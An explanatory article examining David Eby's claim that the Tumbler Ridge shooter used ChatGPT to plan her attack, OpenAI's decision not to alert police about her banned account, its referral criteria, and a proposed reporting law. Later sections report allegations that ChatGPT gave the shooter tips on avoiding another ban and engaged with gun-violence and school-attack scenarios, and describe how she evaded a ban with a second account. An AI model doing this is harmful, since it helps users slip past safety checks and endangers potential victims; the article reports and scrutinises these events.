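# David Eby's claim that the Tumbler Ridge shooter used ChatGPT to plan the attack

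## What happened in Tumbler Ridge?

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, Canada, and then killed herself. Eight months earlier, OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, had banned her account over violent content but had not told the police. David Eby, then the premier (head of government) of British Columbia, said that OpenAI could have prevented the killings. In May 2026 he told the Web Summit, a technology conference in Vancouver, that the shooter had used ChatGPT to plan the attack. He also asked Canada's federal government to set a minimum reporting threshold in law, meaning a level of danger at which an AI company must tell the police about a user.

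These claims need separate evidence. OpenAI has confirmed that the shooter had an account and that it banned her. That doesn't establish whether she planned the attack with ChatGPT, or whether a call to the police in June 2025 would have stopped her. Even answering both questions would not settle whether a reporting law is a good idea.

### The attack and the toll

Tumbler Ridge is a mining town in northeastern British Columbia, about 100 kilometres from the Alberta border and more than 1,000 from Vancouver. The 2021 census counted 2,399 residents, though the mayor, Darryl Krakowka, says the population is closer to 2,700. "I probably know every one of the victims," he told reporters, according to *Tumbler Ridge B.C. school shooting*, a Global News story carried by the Toronto radio station Q107. The town's only secondary school has fewer than 200 students in Grades 7 to 12, roughly ages 12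 to 18. Van Rootselaar once attended the school.

She killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at the family home. She then went to the school and killed a teacher's aide and five pupils aged 12 and 13, according to CP24, a Toronto news channel. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) received the first call from the school at about 1:20 p.m. Pacific time, and local officers arrived within two minutes. Soon after they went in, they found the shooter dead, apparently by suicide.

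Reports still differ on whether eight or nine people died, partly because of an early police mistake and partly because some include the shooter. The first police statement, B.C. RCMP's *Police Emergency Alert incident in Tumbler Ridge cancelled* (2026), listed six victims dead in the school, two dead at a residence and one who had died on the way to hospital. That made nine victims, or ten deaths with the shooter. The next day, B.C. RCMP's *Tumbler Ridge fatal shootings* (2026) corrected this to eight victims, or nine deaths with the shooter, because one person police had believed dead was alive. She was one of two wounded people airlifted to hospital. The first statement had listed both airlifted patients as well as a death in transit, so police seem to have counted her twice.

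The corrected toll is nine deaths, made up of eight victims and the shooter. Stories from the first night, such as Global News' *9 dead, shooter dead, 25 injured in Tumbler Ridge, B.C. school shooting*, wrongly reported nine victims plus the shooter. When later stories give the figure as nine, they usually include the shooter, which is correct as a count of the dead but misleading as a count of the people she killed. CTV News corrected its toll to "nine, not 10" by counting eight victims and the shooter. Months later, Hitchins (2026), in *Tumbler Ridge RCMP detachment updates on shooting investigation*, still wrote of a mass shooting that killed nine people.

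The usual figure of 27 injured combines the two people airlifted with serious injuries and about 25 others whom medical staff assessed at the town's clinic. On 11 February the B.C. RCMP said those assessments had found no discernible physical injuries. So 27 is closer to a count of people who received medical attention than of people with wounds, although it leaves out any psychological harm to other pupils and staff. The two who were seriously injured were a 19-year-old woman and a 12-year-old girl. The girl's brain injury has left her with permanent disabilities, and she did not leave hospital until October.

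The Tumbler Ridge shooting was Canada's deadliest since 2020, when a gunman in Nova Scotia shot 13 people dead and set fires that killed nine more. The last deadlier attack at a Canadian school was in 1989, when a man murdered 14 women at the École Polytechnique in Montreal. A killing on this scale would have led to demands for new laws regardless of what the killer had typed into a chatbot.

The police did not announce a motive. They already knew Van Rootselaar from mental-health calls to the home, and had once temporarily removed guns from it. On 11 February Dwayne McDonald, who commands the RCMP in British Columbia, said investigators believed that she had acted alone. An arrest and a conspiracy charge now call that view into question. *'I shot them'* (Holliday, 2026) reported the arrest in October of a 30-year-old from Washington state. The conspiracy charge had not yet come to trial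 when The Canadian Press published *A timeline before and after mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, B.C* (2026) in late November.

### How ChatGPT entered the story

The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) made the ChatGPT account public on Friday 20 February, ten days after the attack. People familiar with the matter told the newspaper that Van Rootselaar had described scenarios of gun violence to the chatbot over several days in June 2025. An automated system flagged the conversations for staff to review. OpenAI then banned the account but made no referral, meaning that it did not pass her details or conversations to the police, because in its judgement she did not pose an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. The company confirmed the ban and the decision the same day, according to The Independent's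 *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago* and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). On the Saturday an RCMP spokesman confirmed that OpenAI had contacted investigators, but only after the attack, according to the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*. The following week O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave the same sequence of events in a letter to the federal government and disclosed that the shooter had also held a second account. OpenAI's admission that it banned the account and did not tell the police is good evidence, because both facts were against its interest to admit. In February the evidence for what the chats contained was weaker, because the Journal's description came from unnamed people and the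 company's own phrase, "furtherance of violent activities", was only a category of misuse.

### The people and institutions involved

Eby spoke about OpenAI from February onwards as premier and leader of the province's New Democratic Party (NDP), which had governed for nearly a decade. He called an election two years early, lost it on 24 October to the Conservatives, who won a majority, and resigned as party leader that night (The Canadian Press, *B.C. election latest*, 2026). Lorne Doerkson is now premier. Eby keeps his seat in the legislature, but he is the only NDP member without a role in the party's shadow cabinet (Depner, *Former B.C. premier David Eby won't serve as Opposition critic*, 2026). With Eby out of office, the campaign for a reporting law has lost its best-placed advocate, at least for now.

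His federal counterpart was Evan Solomon, who in February was Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation. The Wire Report's *Solomon summons OpenAI officials over Tumbler Ridge report* (2026) describes how Solomon called OpenAI's safety staff to Ottawa three days after the Journal's story. They met on 24 February. The ministers for justice, public safety and culture also attended, which suggests that a reporting rule would affect several departments. O'Leary's letter two days later was OpenAI's response to the meeting.

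OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed in February to meet Eby. In April he published a letter in the town's local newspaper, Tumbler RidgeLines, saying he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the authorities before the attack, Fortune (2026) reported. In the words Fortune quoted, he did not address whether ChatGPT had helped to plan the attack, so the apology does not settle that question.

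The RCMP is a federal force, but British Columbia, like most provinces, hires it under contract to serve as the provincial police. A few cities, including Vancouver, run their own departments, but small towns such as Tumbler Ridge rely on the RCMP. OpenAI considered contacting the RCMP in 2025. The contract gives the provincial government a say over budgets and priorities, but no control over criminal investigations. Officers may brief a premier on a case, but the premier's public statements about it are still a politician's account rather than a police finding.

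### Why Eby took the proposal to Ottawa

Canada's constitution divides lawmaking between the federal Parliament and the ten provinces. The provinces run the schools and most of the health system. They also legislate on "property and civil rights", which covers contracts, much of privacy law between private parties, and civil claims such as negligence suits. Parliament makes criminal law and most firearms law, the latter because the Supreme Court of Canada held in 2000 that national gun licensing and registration were a valid use of the criminal-law power.

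On the first night, Nina Krieger, the provincial minister of public safety, announced that British Columbia was sending trauma counsellors to the town, while education officials kept in contact with the school district. Eby's government could do this on its own authority, but it could not have tightened the Criminal Code or changed who may own a rifle, because those powers are federal.

A duty on AI companies to report dangerous users does not fall neatly under federal or provincial jurisdiction, and there are precedents at both levels. British Columbia requires hospitals to tell the police when they treat a gunshot or stab wound, and since 2011 Parliament has required internet providers to report child sexual abuse material. A provincial law with fines for companies that broke it was at least conceivable, so a lack of provincial power does not fully explain why Eby went to Ottawa.

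Such a law would have had serious weaknesses, though. The province could not have made a company's silence a crime under the Criminal Code. A company might also have challenged the law in court, arguing that a service operating across the country and from abroad is a federal matter. Even if the law had survived, it would have covered only one province. Van Rootselaar lived in British Columbia, but the next user to alarm OpenAI's reviewers might live in Alberta or Ontario. If each province wrote its own rule, staff in San Francisco would have to work out where a user lived before they knew which threshold applied.

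Eby based his argument on this last point. CP24 reported that he told reporters in Victoria, the provincial capital, on 26 February that AI companies could not be trusted to set their own thresholds and should all follow the same national one. By then, his attorney general had written to the federal government, offering to help draft an online harms law that would include a national standard for AI. The federal government was already planning legislation that could include one. The Logic, a Canadian business news outlet, reported that ministers were planning two bills, on privacy and on online harms, and were prepared to use them if OpenAI did not change its safety protocols quickly.

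## What did Eby say about ChatGPT, and when?

When Eby began asking Ottawa for a national standard in February 2026, he complained that OpenAI had seen something alarming about the shooter and had not told the police. On 12 May, at the Web Summit in Vancouver, he said she had used ChatGPT to plan the attack, according to reporters who covered the speech. The May accusation makes ChatGPT one of the tools of the attack, whereas the February one would be just as serious if she had written to a friend through an email service whose staff happened to read her messages.

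No known report has Eby making this claim about the shooter before May. On 26 February, he told reporters that nobody yet knew whether OpenAI had helped her plan the attack. The May claim is known only from paraphrase, because no published quotation from the speech includes it.

### February: anger at OpenAI's silence

Eby first responded cautiously, in a written statement on Saturday 21 February, the day after The Wall Street Journal revealed the banned account. In the statement, published on BC Gov News, the province's official news site, he called the reports "profoundly disturbing" but said that they "allege" OpenAI had relevant intelligence before the shootings. He said police were seeking orders to preserve any evidence held by social media platforms and AI companies. He did not blame ChatGPT, and did not yet say that OpenAI could have stopped the killings.

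His government did have its own complaint about OpenAI. That Saturday, The Canadian Press (2026) reported that the company had met provincial officials the day after the shooting and had not mentioned its concerns about the shooter. On Monday 23 February Eby gave reporters a fuller timeline, which appears in CFJC Today's *Eby says it looks like OpenAI could have prevented ‘horrific’ Tumbler Ridge* (2026). OpenAI was considering opening an office in British Columbia and, by coincidence, had arranged meetings with the province for 10 and 11 February. Rick Glumac, the minister of state for artificial intelligence, met the company at about 1:30 p.m. on the day of the attack, about ten minutes after police received the first call from the school. Meghan Sali, Eby's principal secretary, met its representatives the next day, a couple of hours after police had named Van Rootselaar. On 12 February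 OpenAI asked Sali how to contact the RCMP. Eby said the company had disclosed no concerns at either meeting, and that "the time frame is what makes me angry."

The 10 February meeting doesn't justify much of that anger. Police had not yet announced an attack or named the shooter, so OpenAI could not have connected the shooting with an account it had closed eight months earlier. Its silence on 11 February is harder to excuse, although the people it sent to discuss a new office may not have known what the safety staff were finding. At most, the timeline suggests that OpenAI took about a day to contact the police once it had a name to search for. That delay could not have led to any deaths, because the killings were already over.

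On 23 February, Eby was still hedging about whether OpenAI could have prevented the shooting. "From the outside, it looks like OpenAI had the opportunity to prevent this tragedy," he said. He said he was angry about it but was not trying to rush to judgement. He wanted the company to explain its decisions, and promised that the public would learn what had happened through a coroner's inquest or a public inquiry. He was already pressing Ottawa for a national threshold, which The Canadian Press described that day as covering people "plotting and threatening violence".

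Among Eby's political opponents, Emily Lowan, leader of the B.C. Green Party, called OpenAI's silence "wildly irresponsible". Gavin Dew, who spoke on AI for the provincial Conservatives, said the families deserved answers but also wanted a debate about how to balance prevention against privacy and individual freedom.

By Thursday 26 February, Eby had stopped hedging. OpenAI's letter to the federal government became public that day, and provincial representatives met the company. Eby then told reporters in Victoria that OpenAI "could have prevented this incident if they had the right standard in place", according to *Federal AI minister disappointed with OpenAI* (Brooke, 2026) on the news site Island Social Trends. When he announced that Altman had agreed to meet him, Eby said he wanted Altman to understand that his team's choice to stay silent "has resulted in the devastation" in Tumbler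 Ridge, CP24 reported. Eby was already blaming the deaths on OpenAI's decision, but he did not say that anything ChatGPT had told the shooter was responsible.

Eby said that OpenAI "openly" acknowledged it could have prevented the attack, which overstated what the company had conceded. O'Leary wrote in the letter that OpenAI would have referred the account to the police under its newer rules, but she did not say that the police would then have stopped the shooter. Eby called the improved rules "cold comfort" for the families.

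At the same press conference, Eby said "We don't have all the information" and listed gaps in what was known about OpenAI, the shooter's contact with the mental-health system and the guns. He had told Northern Health, the regional health authority, to collect its records for the police and for any later public process. Police had the ChatGPT transcripts, and he expected their contents to become public eventually. He also called AI "just one piece" of the story and asked what other chances there would have been to prevent the attack if the shooter had never logged in to OpenAI's service.

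Eby also addressed planning at that time. In Brooke's paraphrase, he said it was not known whether OpenAI had assisted the shooter in planning. This doesn't flatly contradict what he said in May, because she could have used ChatGPT to write out a plan without getting any useful help from it. Still, reporters were already discussing the planning question in February, and Eby treated it as open then.

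The next day, on a tour of a hospital construction site in Vancouver, he gave OpenAI some credit. The Canadian Press' *Eby credits OpenAI for coming clean after mass killings in Tumbler Ridge* (2026) quotes him saying the company "did come forward" and "didn't try to cover it up after the fact". This limited credit was fair, because the press did not force OpenAI to go to the RCMP. It had asked for a police contact on 12 February, eight days before the Journal's story. But Eby also said that a "colossal, horrific mistake" was the most generous description he could offer of OpenAI's failure to alert the authorities before the attack.

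The earliest direct quotation in which Eby links planning with AI tools comes from the same remarks on 27 February. He wanted Altman to support a national threshold, with consequences for companies that did not report people who were planning violence and "using these tools to develop those plans". He was describing users a future law should cover and did not say that Van Rootselaar had been one of them, though a listener could easily have assumed it because her case prompted the proposal. Fortune reported that, in a CBC interview the same month, he called a consistent national standard the only way to hold the companies accountable.

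### The call with Altman and the apology

Eby and Altman spoke by video on Thursday 5 March. O'Leary, Mayor Krakowka and members of Eby's staff joined them. According to Q107's *B.C. premier says OpenAI CEO is prepared to apologize to Tumbler Ridge*, Eby requested an apology to the community and wanted OpenAI to join him in asking the federal government for a duty to report, with a minimum threshold for every AI company in Canada.

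Altman agreed to apologise, but his answer to the second request was vaguer. Eby said that OpenAI would work with the province on recommendations for a standard that "would be effective and that could actually be implemented". That wording would let OpenAI help draft recommendations without supporting any particular legal duty, and object to a proposed rule as unworkable. CJDC-TV's *OpenAI CEO agreed to apologize to Tumbler Ridge community, says B.C. premier* reported that OpenAI confirmed both commitments to CTV News that evening.

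Eby described his call with Altman as "tough", but he found Altman "responsive", according to CKOM, a Saskatchewan radio station that carried The Canadian Press' account, and acknowledged that Altman had been under no obligation to take part. Based on his staff's review, he suggested that OpenAI had better reporting standards than any similar company in Canada. He still thought those standards inadequate because they left the choice with the company, which could again decide not to report. He said that OpenAI should not have "a panel of experts that deliberates it internally", but should have to give the information to the police and let them decide what to do with it.

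Eby was slightly more cautious about prevention than he had been the previous week, saying that OpenAI had had the opportunity to notify the authorities and "potentially even to prevent this tragedy". But he spoke more strongly about ChatGPT itself. He argued that voluntary safeguards might fail again, said that nobody knew this better than the people of Tumbler Ridge, and described a danger that people would turn to the technology "to be more effective in killing" than they could be without it.

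Eby was speaking about people in general and did not say outright that ChatGPT had made Van Rootselaar more effective. But the sentence makes little sense as a lesson from Tumbler Ridge unless it had. It is the closest he came before May to saying that the chatbot helped her, and only a week earlier he had called that question open. CJDC-TV's report includes no evidence from him for his change of position, and OpenAI had not released details of how she had used the account.

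Larry Neufeld, the Conservative member of the provincial legislature for the area, watched Eby's press conference. He accepted that AI's role in the Tumbler Ridge shooting needed examination, but he worried that "the focus is being moved away from the mental health component". He blamed the province's mental-health system for two mass killings within a year, the shooting and the April 2025 attack on Vancouver's Lapu-Lapu Day festival, which killed 11 people. As an opposition politician, he had an interest in blaming a provincial service. But Eby had said at the same press conference that there were serious questions about the mental-health system and about why there had been guns in the house. That week the chief coroner, Jatinder Baidwan, announced that an inquest would consider the role of AI.

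The apology took another seven weeks. Altman's letter, dated 23 April, appeared the next day in Tumbler RidgeLines' *OpenAI apologizes to Tumbler Ridge* (2026). He explained the delay by saying that he, Eby and Krakowka had agreed the town needed time to grieve. He apologised only for OpenAI not alerting the police to "the account that was banned in June". He did not mention the shooter's second account. He did not mention a reporting law either, although he renewed his promise to Eby and Krakowka to look for ways to prevent similar tragedies and said OpenAI would keep working with "all levels of government".

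Eby answered that the apology was "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient for the devastation done to the families". News outlets put the rebuke in their headlines, including Daily Hive's *B.C. premier calls OpenAI CEO's Tumbler Ridge apology 'grossly insufficient'* (2026). He had said much the same on 5 March, before Altman wrote the apology. Many people who replied to Eby's post objected, as Neufeld had, that OpenAI was only one factor in the attack. By September Eby's relations with OpenAI were much worse, and he was blaming new lawsuits on its decision to leave mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

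Shortly before the letter appeared, Eby said at a press conference with Krakowka that the RCMP investigation was in its final stages. He may therefore have learned something from the police that spring that made him more confident about how the shooter had used ChatGPT. If so, he did not cite it when he spoke at the Web Summit.

### A pitch to the technology industry

Eby made the new allegation on Tuesday 12 May at the Web Summit, a four-day event at the Vancouver Convention Centre. More than 20,000 people attended, including founders, investors and exhibitors such as Microsoft and Google. Daily Hive's *Current and former Vancouver mayors kick off Web Summit next week* had listed Eby for a panel on growing the province's technology sector, and most of what reporters recorded from his appearance was about that. He raised the shooting as his example of the harm AI can do, then returned to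 the benefits.

Eby said British Columbia was at both "the extremely positive end of AI and the extremely negative end", according to BCBusiness' *5 major takeaways from Web Summit Vancouver 2026* (2026). On the positive side, he counted 600 AI companies in the province, about three-quarters of them "revenue-positive", which could mean either that they make a profit or only that they have sales. He praised the province's research and called himself a "huge optimist" about AI. He had also been optimistic before the conference. On 5 March, just after the difficult call with Altman, he spoke of the technology's "incredible promise" in medicine and on climate change.

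Much of his economic case rested on electricity. Data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models, need a great deal of it around the clock. BC Hydro, the province's utility, sells cheap power, mostly from dams, which Eby called a "huge advantage". He also recognized that low rates could attract more demand than the province could supply. CKOM, in The Canadian Press' longer report of the speech, noted that the government had responded in January by making technology projects that use a lot of power compete for a limited supply. It set aside 300 megawatts for AI and another 100 for data centres every two years.

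The day before Eby spoke, the Canadian telecommunications company Telus and Evan Solomon had announced three AI data centres, two in Vancouver and one in Kamloops, British Columbia. Telus expects them to draw 150 megawatts by 2032. The Canadian Press put this at 12 to 14 per cent of the output of Site C, a new dam in the province's northeast, the same region as Tumbler Ridge.

The comparison makes the demand look smaller than it is. If 150 megawatts is 12 to 14 per cent of the total, the total is roughly 1,070 to 1,250 megawatts. That is about what Site C can produce with all its turbines running, but no dam runs at full capacity all year. BC Hydro has long estimated Site C's yearly production at about 5,100 gigawatt-hours, an average of around 580 megawatts. Data centres that drew 150 megawatts day and night would use about a quarter of that.

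Telus also promised that the three centres would use 90 per cent less water than traditional data centres and that their waste heat would warm more than 150,000 homes in Metro Vancouver. The heating figure must depend almost entirely on the two Vancouver sites, because Kamloops is a few hundred kilometres away. Anne Pasek, who studies media, culture and the environment at Trent University in Ontario, called the design "a harm-reduction approach". She thought it could reduce the damage data centres do but would not make them sustainable. She also had financial concerns, saying that data-centre companies have often packed up and left, and asking what would happen "when the bubble pops".

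Eby justified the public funding partly by saying that other governments would pay. He said that companies in the province were getting calls from elsewhere, and gave the example of an offer from Alabama of $100 million and tax credits to move a facility there. He argued that federal and provincial funding helped such companies expand and kept them in British Columbia. He did not name the company in the reported remarks, so outsiders cannot check the offer or tell whether the firm would have moved. Ravi Kahlon, the provincial jobs minister, said at the conference that the government now invested where it expected a return, whereas in the past it had simply given out grants.

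The other part of Eby's argument was about control. He described "sovereign AI capacity" as a matter of national importance on which the province had to work with Ottawa. In the Telus plan, this meant keeping computing power and data in Canada. It did not mean public AI, in which public bodies would build and run the models. Telus is a private company, and Eby was offering the industry public money and electricity while leaving it privately owned.

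He asked for one restraint in return, saying the province wanted "a minimum threshold for reporting to law enforcement" when people were "using these tools to plan harm to others". This guardrail would be a legal rule for companies. No published account reports that he proposed a technical limit on ChatGPT's answers, which would be the more obvious remedy if his main concern were that the chatbot had helped a killer to plan.

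### What he said about the shooter

No recording or transcript of the session appears to be public, so the wording of Eby's central claim is known only through reporters. The Canadian Press published two versions of its story. In the longer one, Darryl Greer paraphrased Eby as saying that Van Rootselaar "used ChatGPT to plan the shooting, resulting in the deaths of eight victims". This most naturally means that the shooting resulted in the deaths, which nobody disputes. The shorter version attributes the deaths to the use of ChatGPT.

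That small change in grammar makes the accusation much larger. A killer can use a tool in planning without it affecting the outcome, for example if she would have drawn up the same plan on paper or had already settled everything that mattered. Saying that using ChatGPT caused eight deaths means that at least some of the victims would be alive if she hadn't used it. Eby may have meant that, given his remark in March about people becoming more effective in killing. But both versions of the sentence are The Canadian Press's summaries, and the longer story seems to be the later one. If so, the agency dropped the causal wording when it expanded the report, perhaps only because an editor tidied the sentence. These summaries are poor evidence that Eby made the stronger claim.

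BCBusiness, a Vancouver magazine, also covered the speech and quoted parts that The Canadian Press did not. Its writer, Mihika Agarwal, described Eby as "alleging the shooter used OpenAI’s chatbot technology while planning the attack". This wording is weaker still, because "while planning" places the chats in the same period as the planning but leaves open what she used the chatbot for. Agarwal also marked the claim as unproven by writing "alleging", whereas The Canadian Press wrote only that he "said" it.

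Eby almost certainly connected ChatGPT with the planning of the attack, since two journalists writing separately are unlikely to have imagined the same allegation. It is less clear how firmly he did so. The published quotation is mostly about the limits of his knowledge. "We don't know all the content of the chats," he said. He added that the chats were "sufficiently concerning" that OpenAI employees had "allegedly" petitioned to call the police, and that the company had decided against it.

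That explanation supports his February complaint better than his May one. If employees wanted to call the police, they must have found the chats alarming, but violent fantasies, threats or an obvious obsession with guns can alarm people without involving a plan for a particular attack. The alarm also dated from June 2025, eight months before the shooting, and the claim that staff had wanted to alert the police had been public since the Journal's story in February. So the only reason Eby gave in the published quotations was one he already had on 26 February, when he said it was not known whether OpenAI had helped with the planning. He may have had better reasons, since "we don't know all" leaves open that he knew some, and whether the claim was right depends on the chats themselves.

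He also told the audience that the province had seen the "human fallibility" of the technology. That phrase fits a company whose staff saw a warning and made the wrong decision better than it fits a chatbot that helped someone to kill.

The most likely explanation for the change in his language is that he gradually began to describe the shooter in the terms he used for the law he wanted. Since 27 February he had been asking for a rule about people who use AI to plan violence, with Tumbler Ridge as his example. But the shooter is a clear example of someone the rule would cover only if she planned violence in her chats. OpenAI said it made no referral because it had seen no "credible and imminent planning" in the account it banned, so when Eby said she had used ChatGPT to plan the attack, he was asserting something the company said it had not found.

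## Why did OpenAI not warn the police?

OpenAI says the shooter's account broke its rules on violence but did not meet its test for referring it to police. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by Edelson PC, a law firm that now represents victims' families, quotes OpenAI's test, which required "an imminent and credible risk" of serious physical harm.

OpenAI may well have applied its rule's "imminent" requirement correctly, since the attack came eight months after the review and few people would call a danger that far off imminent. But OpenAI wrote the rule, and it now says it would refer the same account to the police, so the rule deserves at least as much scrutiny as the people who applied it.

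### The June 2025 review

ChatGPT has too many users for staff to read every conversation, so OpenAI uses software to flag worrying ones. OpenAI's policy post *Our commitment to community safety* (28 April 2026) lists several kinds of this software, including classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) and blocklists. In June 2025 the automated system flagged Van Rootselaar's account and human reviewers took over. According to O'Leary's letter to the federal government, the reviewers had to decide whether she had broken the usage policies and whether the account warranted a referral.

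Those questions can have different answers, because someone can break the rules with violent fantasies that put nobody in danger. For that person, a ban without a police visit might be about right.

The April post describes the review process as it stood ten months later, so staff may have followed a different one in 2025. Reviewers read the flagged messages alongside the surrounding conversation and look for patterns over time. They can dismiss the case, act against the account or escalate the case to investigators, who assess the risk against structured criteria. Reviewers escalate only a limited subset of cases.

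About a dozen OpenAI employees debated Van Rootselaar's case, according to The Wall Street Journal. Some of them read her messages as a sign of possible real-world violence and urged the company's leaders to alert Canadian police, but the leaders decided against it. OpenAI has confirmed that it considered a referral, but the reports of how many employees were involved and that they disagreed come from the Journal's unnamed sources.

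Fortune later blurred this account by reporting that the dozen employees decided not to alert the authorities. The Journal had reported that some of them wanted to and their superiors refused. The difference matters because, if the decision was an error of judgement, the leaders in the Journal's version had a chance to correct it when their own staff warned them.

Lawyers for the victims go further than the Journal, which referred to "some employees". Edelson PC (2026) summarises complaints alleging that a specialised safety team found a credible and specific threat of gun violence against real people, and that leaders overruled the team's advice to notify the RCMP. If the complaints are right, OpenAI's own specialists thought the case met the "credible" half of the test. But a "credible and specific" threat is not necessarily "imminent", so the leaders could have followed the rule as written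 while rejecting their experts' advice.

Thirty more complaints were filed in federal court in San Francisco on 2 September. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reported that people present at the shooting, including students, accuse executives of protecting the company's public image. According to Claims Journal (2026), the plaintiffs allege that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, was responsible for the decision not to warn the police. Jason Kwon, another OpenAI executive, replied that it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the original referral decision.

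The disagreement between staff and leaders is better supported than the alleged motive. People familiar with the matter described the disagreement to the Journal before any of the victims sued. The claim that leaders stayed silent to protect OpenAI's image comes from the plaintiffs, who still have to prove it. If Kwon is right about Lehane, someone other than Lehane made the decision.

OpenAI gave the Journal a different explanation, saying that in such cases it weighs the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress that an unnecessary police visit can cause a family. Laura Huey, a sociologist at Western University in Ontario, told Global News that companies like OpenAI are ultimately interested in "protecting their assets and their business". Both explanations fit what happened, because a company that reports its users too readily will invade their privacy and lose their trust.

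In late April 2025, after a mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI identified an account that it believed belonged to the suspect and gave the information to the police, according to a company statement quoted by Mother Jones, an American magazine. So when OpenAI reviewed the Tumbler Ridge account about two months later, it already had reason to think that a mass shooter might be a ChatGPT user.

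Mother Jones also relays a Journal report of 2 May 2026 about a similar case, in which a Texas teenager spent hours with ChatGPT on scenarios for attacking his school. OpenAI's leaders again chose not to contact the authorities. As far as the company knows, he has not been violent since. His case makes it harder to treat Tumbler Ridge as a single lapse, but it also illustrates why reviewers hesitate, because many people who alarm them will never attack anyone.

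### What the old test left out

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria "more flexible" because a dangerous user might not discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. This implies that reviewers had previously looked for those details. Someone who described gun violence for days but never named a school or a date could therefore have looked alarming and still not met the earlier criteria.

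O'Leary's letter also describes a slightly narrower test. The published test is about *risk*, but she wrote that OpenAI had found no "credible and imminent *planning*" in the account. A person can be dangerous without having a plan, and may not make one until the last week before an attack. If reviewers required evidence of planning, they applied a stricter test than the one OpenAI described to the public. But the letter may just be loosely worded, since she uses "risk" elsewhere in it.

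OpenAI's public policy did not require it to call the police, even if a human reviewer found that a user posed an imminent threat to others. Gizmodo reported before the Tumbler Ridge shooting that the reviewer *could* report such a user to law enforcement. Eby later wanted to remove that discretion.

Outsiders cannot yet say whether the reviewers misread the chats, because the logs were not public when OpenAI explained its decision. That may change, because the company has failed to keep the logs sealed, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*.

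### How the second account escaped the ban

Banning a user stops her from using the service, provided she can't come back, but it doesn't make her less dangerous. It also means the company can no longer see what she is thinking. If she returns unnoticed, she has the chatbot again and the staff who were worried about her don't know it.

OpenAI had a system for catching people who opened new accounts after a ban for violence, but it missed Van Rootselaar's second account. O'Leary disclosed that the company found the account only after police released her name, and then shared it with them. She didn't say when the shooter had opened it or how it had escaped detection. If a search for her name was enough to find the account in February, it is fair to ask why the system hadn't linked it to her earlier.

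In its letter, OpenAI described the second account as an attempt to "evade our safeguards". The lawsuits, in passages quoted by Futurism, allege that "there were no safeguards to evade" because OpenAI itself told banned users how to open a new account, and that the shooter followed those instructions. Edelson PC says the complaints also allege that she continued the same conversations on the new account and that the company again did nothing. If that is true, the second account gave OpenAI another chance to notice her, closer to the attack.

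In September, Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had given the shooter tips on avoiding another ban, according to MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026). Avoiding a ban may not take much help, though. When a Mother Jones reporter set up a new account for a test in April, it took about 60 seconds. The reporter had not been banned, so the test shows only how easy it is to open a second account, which any system for keeping banned users out has to deal with.

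### The two days after the attack

OpenAI met provincial officials on 11 February to discuss a possible office but did not mention the account. The next day, it asked them how to reach the RCMP. According to the province's statement in Global News' *Federal government raises concerns over OpenAI safety measures after B.C. tragedy* (2026), officials forwarded the request to the province's director of policing and law enforcement services, who connected the company with the police. The province also stated that OpenAI "did not inform any member of government" that it might have evidence about the shootings.

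That last omission is defensible. The chats were potential evidence in a homicide investigation and also a user's private messages, and the provincial officials, who had come to discuss an office, had no role in the case. OpenAI was right to take the material to the police. But it could have contacted the RCMP without the province's help, and it could have told the officials in general terms why it needed a contact.

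The request does suggest that OpenAI had no established way to reach Canada's national police force, even though its policy allowed for emergency referrals. But this cannot explain why OpenAI did not warn the police in June 2025, because it decided against a referral before the question of whom to call arose.

It is not clear exactly when police received each account. The RCMP confirmation reported by the Vancouver Sun gave no date for OpenAI's first contact. O'Leary's letter says the company shared the second account when it discovered it, but gives no date.

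### New criteria, same words

In a letter of 26 February, O'Leary promised that OpenAI would keep improving its referral criteria, set up direct contacts with Canadian police, point distressed users to local sources of help and get better at detecting people who returned after a ban. It would also periodically reassess how readily its automated systems flag violent activity. By late April, OpenAI had a direct contact at the RCMP, according to The Next Web (2026).

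The Next Web described the new criteria as a lower threshold, which they probably are in practice. The February letter and the April policy post both keep the basic test of an "imminent and credible risk", but OpenAI has changed the evidence it needs to conclude that such a risk exists. Reviewers no longer need a user to spell out the target, means and timing, and mental-health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that with these changes, OpenAI would report the banned account to the police if it came across it now.

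This concession is serious but hard to check, because OpenAI made it after learning what the user had done, and any reviewer who knows that will see the warning signs more clearly. A better test would be to give reviewers the June 2025 chats mixed with chats from users who never hurt anyone, without telling them which were which. OpenAI has not reported running such a test.

In her letter of 26 February, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had brought in experts to refine the criteria "several months ago", which would mean before the attack. She did not say when the criteria changed. But if the more flexible criteria were already in force by the end of 2025, OpenAI had a rule under which it would have referred Van Rootselaar's case to the police while she was still alive, and it did not apply the rule because it had already closed her file. Reviewing accounts banned for violence would have been an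 obvious step after such a change, but O'Leary did not mention a review.

### How many users does OpenAI now report?

On 30 October OpenAI disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement worldwide between July and September, or a little over two a day. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company did not say which countries received them, how many led to arrests or how the total compared with any earlier quarter. Without an earlier figure, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the new criteria have led to more referrals.

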